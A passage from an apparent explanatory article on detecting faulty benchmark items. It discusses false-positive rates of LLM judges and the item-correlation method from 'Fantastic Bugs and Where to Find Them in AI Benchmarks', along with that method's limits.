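The rewriting helped overall, since a quarter or more of the items had no detected flaws afterward. The last column probably overstates how often the models introduced new flaws. If an item originally passed 15 of the rules, and the judges wrongly fail 5% of sound items on each rule, they would report at least one "new" flaw in a perfect rewrite 54% of the time. Rewording sound items harmlessly and judging them again would show how many of the new flaws are real, but the paper doesn't include such a test.

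### Finding faults from the pattern of answers

Researchers can also look for faulty items without reading them first. Models that do well on the rest of a benchmark should get a sound item right more often than models that do poorly. If the answer key is wrong, strong models lose the point for giving the correct answer, while some weak models earn it with a wrong one. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) used this idea to search nine benchmarks.

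They start from the common practice of summarising a model by its average score. If that score captures everything relevant about the model's ability, the chance of a correct answer follows the Rasch model from educational testing,

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z)),

where θ is the model's ability and z is the item's difficulty. A more able model then has a better chance on every item, so results on any two items should never be negatively correlated. For each item, Truong and colleagues calculated the average correlation with all the others and sent the 50 most suspicious items in each benchmark to expert reviewers. In the benchmark where this worked best, 42 of the 50 had a real fault.

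An earlier team had revised GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and marked 88 of 997 questions as invalid. The expert found 16 more. Some of the faults were in the grading rather than the question, such as when the grader accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". BenchMarker can't detect this, because its judges have no access to the grading. In a Thai exam, a scanning error had changed the right option from seven to three.

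The correlations don't depend on a judge's opinion of the wording, and calculating them for about 1,000 questions takes a minute. But they require results from many models, and Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 from at least ten organisations. A writer checking an item before release won't have those results, while BenchMarker needs only the item's text. A negative correlation also doesn't always mean that a question is flawed. If a question in a maths benchmark depends on knowing a sport, the models that know the sport may not be the best at maths.

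This method could easily miss length cues. If stronger models are also better at exploiting a cue, the item correlates with the total score just as a good item would. The method also can't find a wrong key on a question so hard that no model's answer ever matches the key, because the correlation can't be calculated when every model gets the same result. A benchmark that admits only questions models fail will have many such questions.
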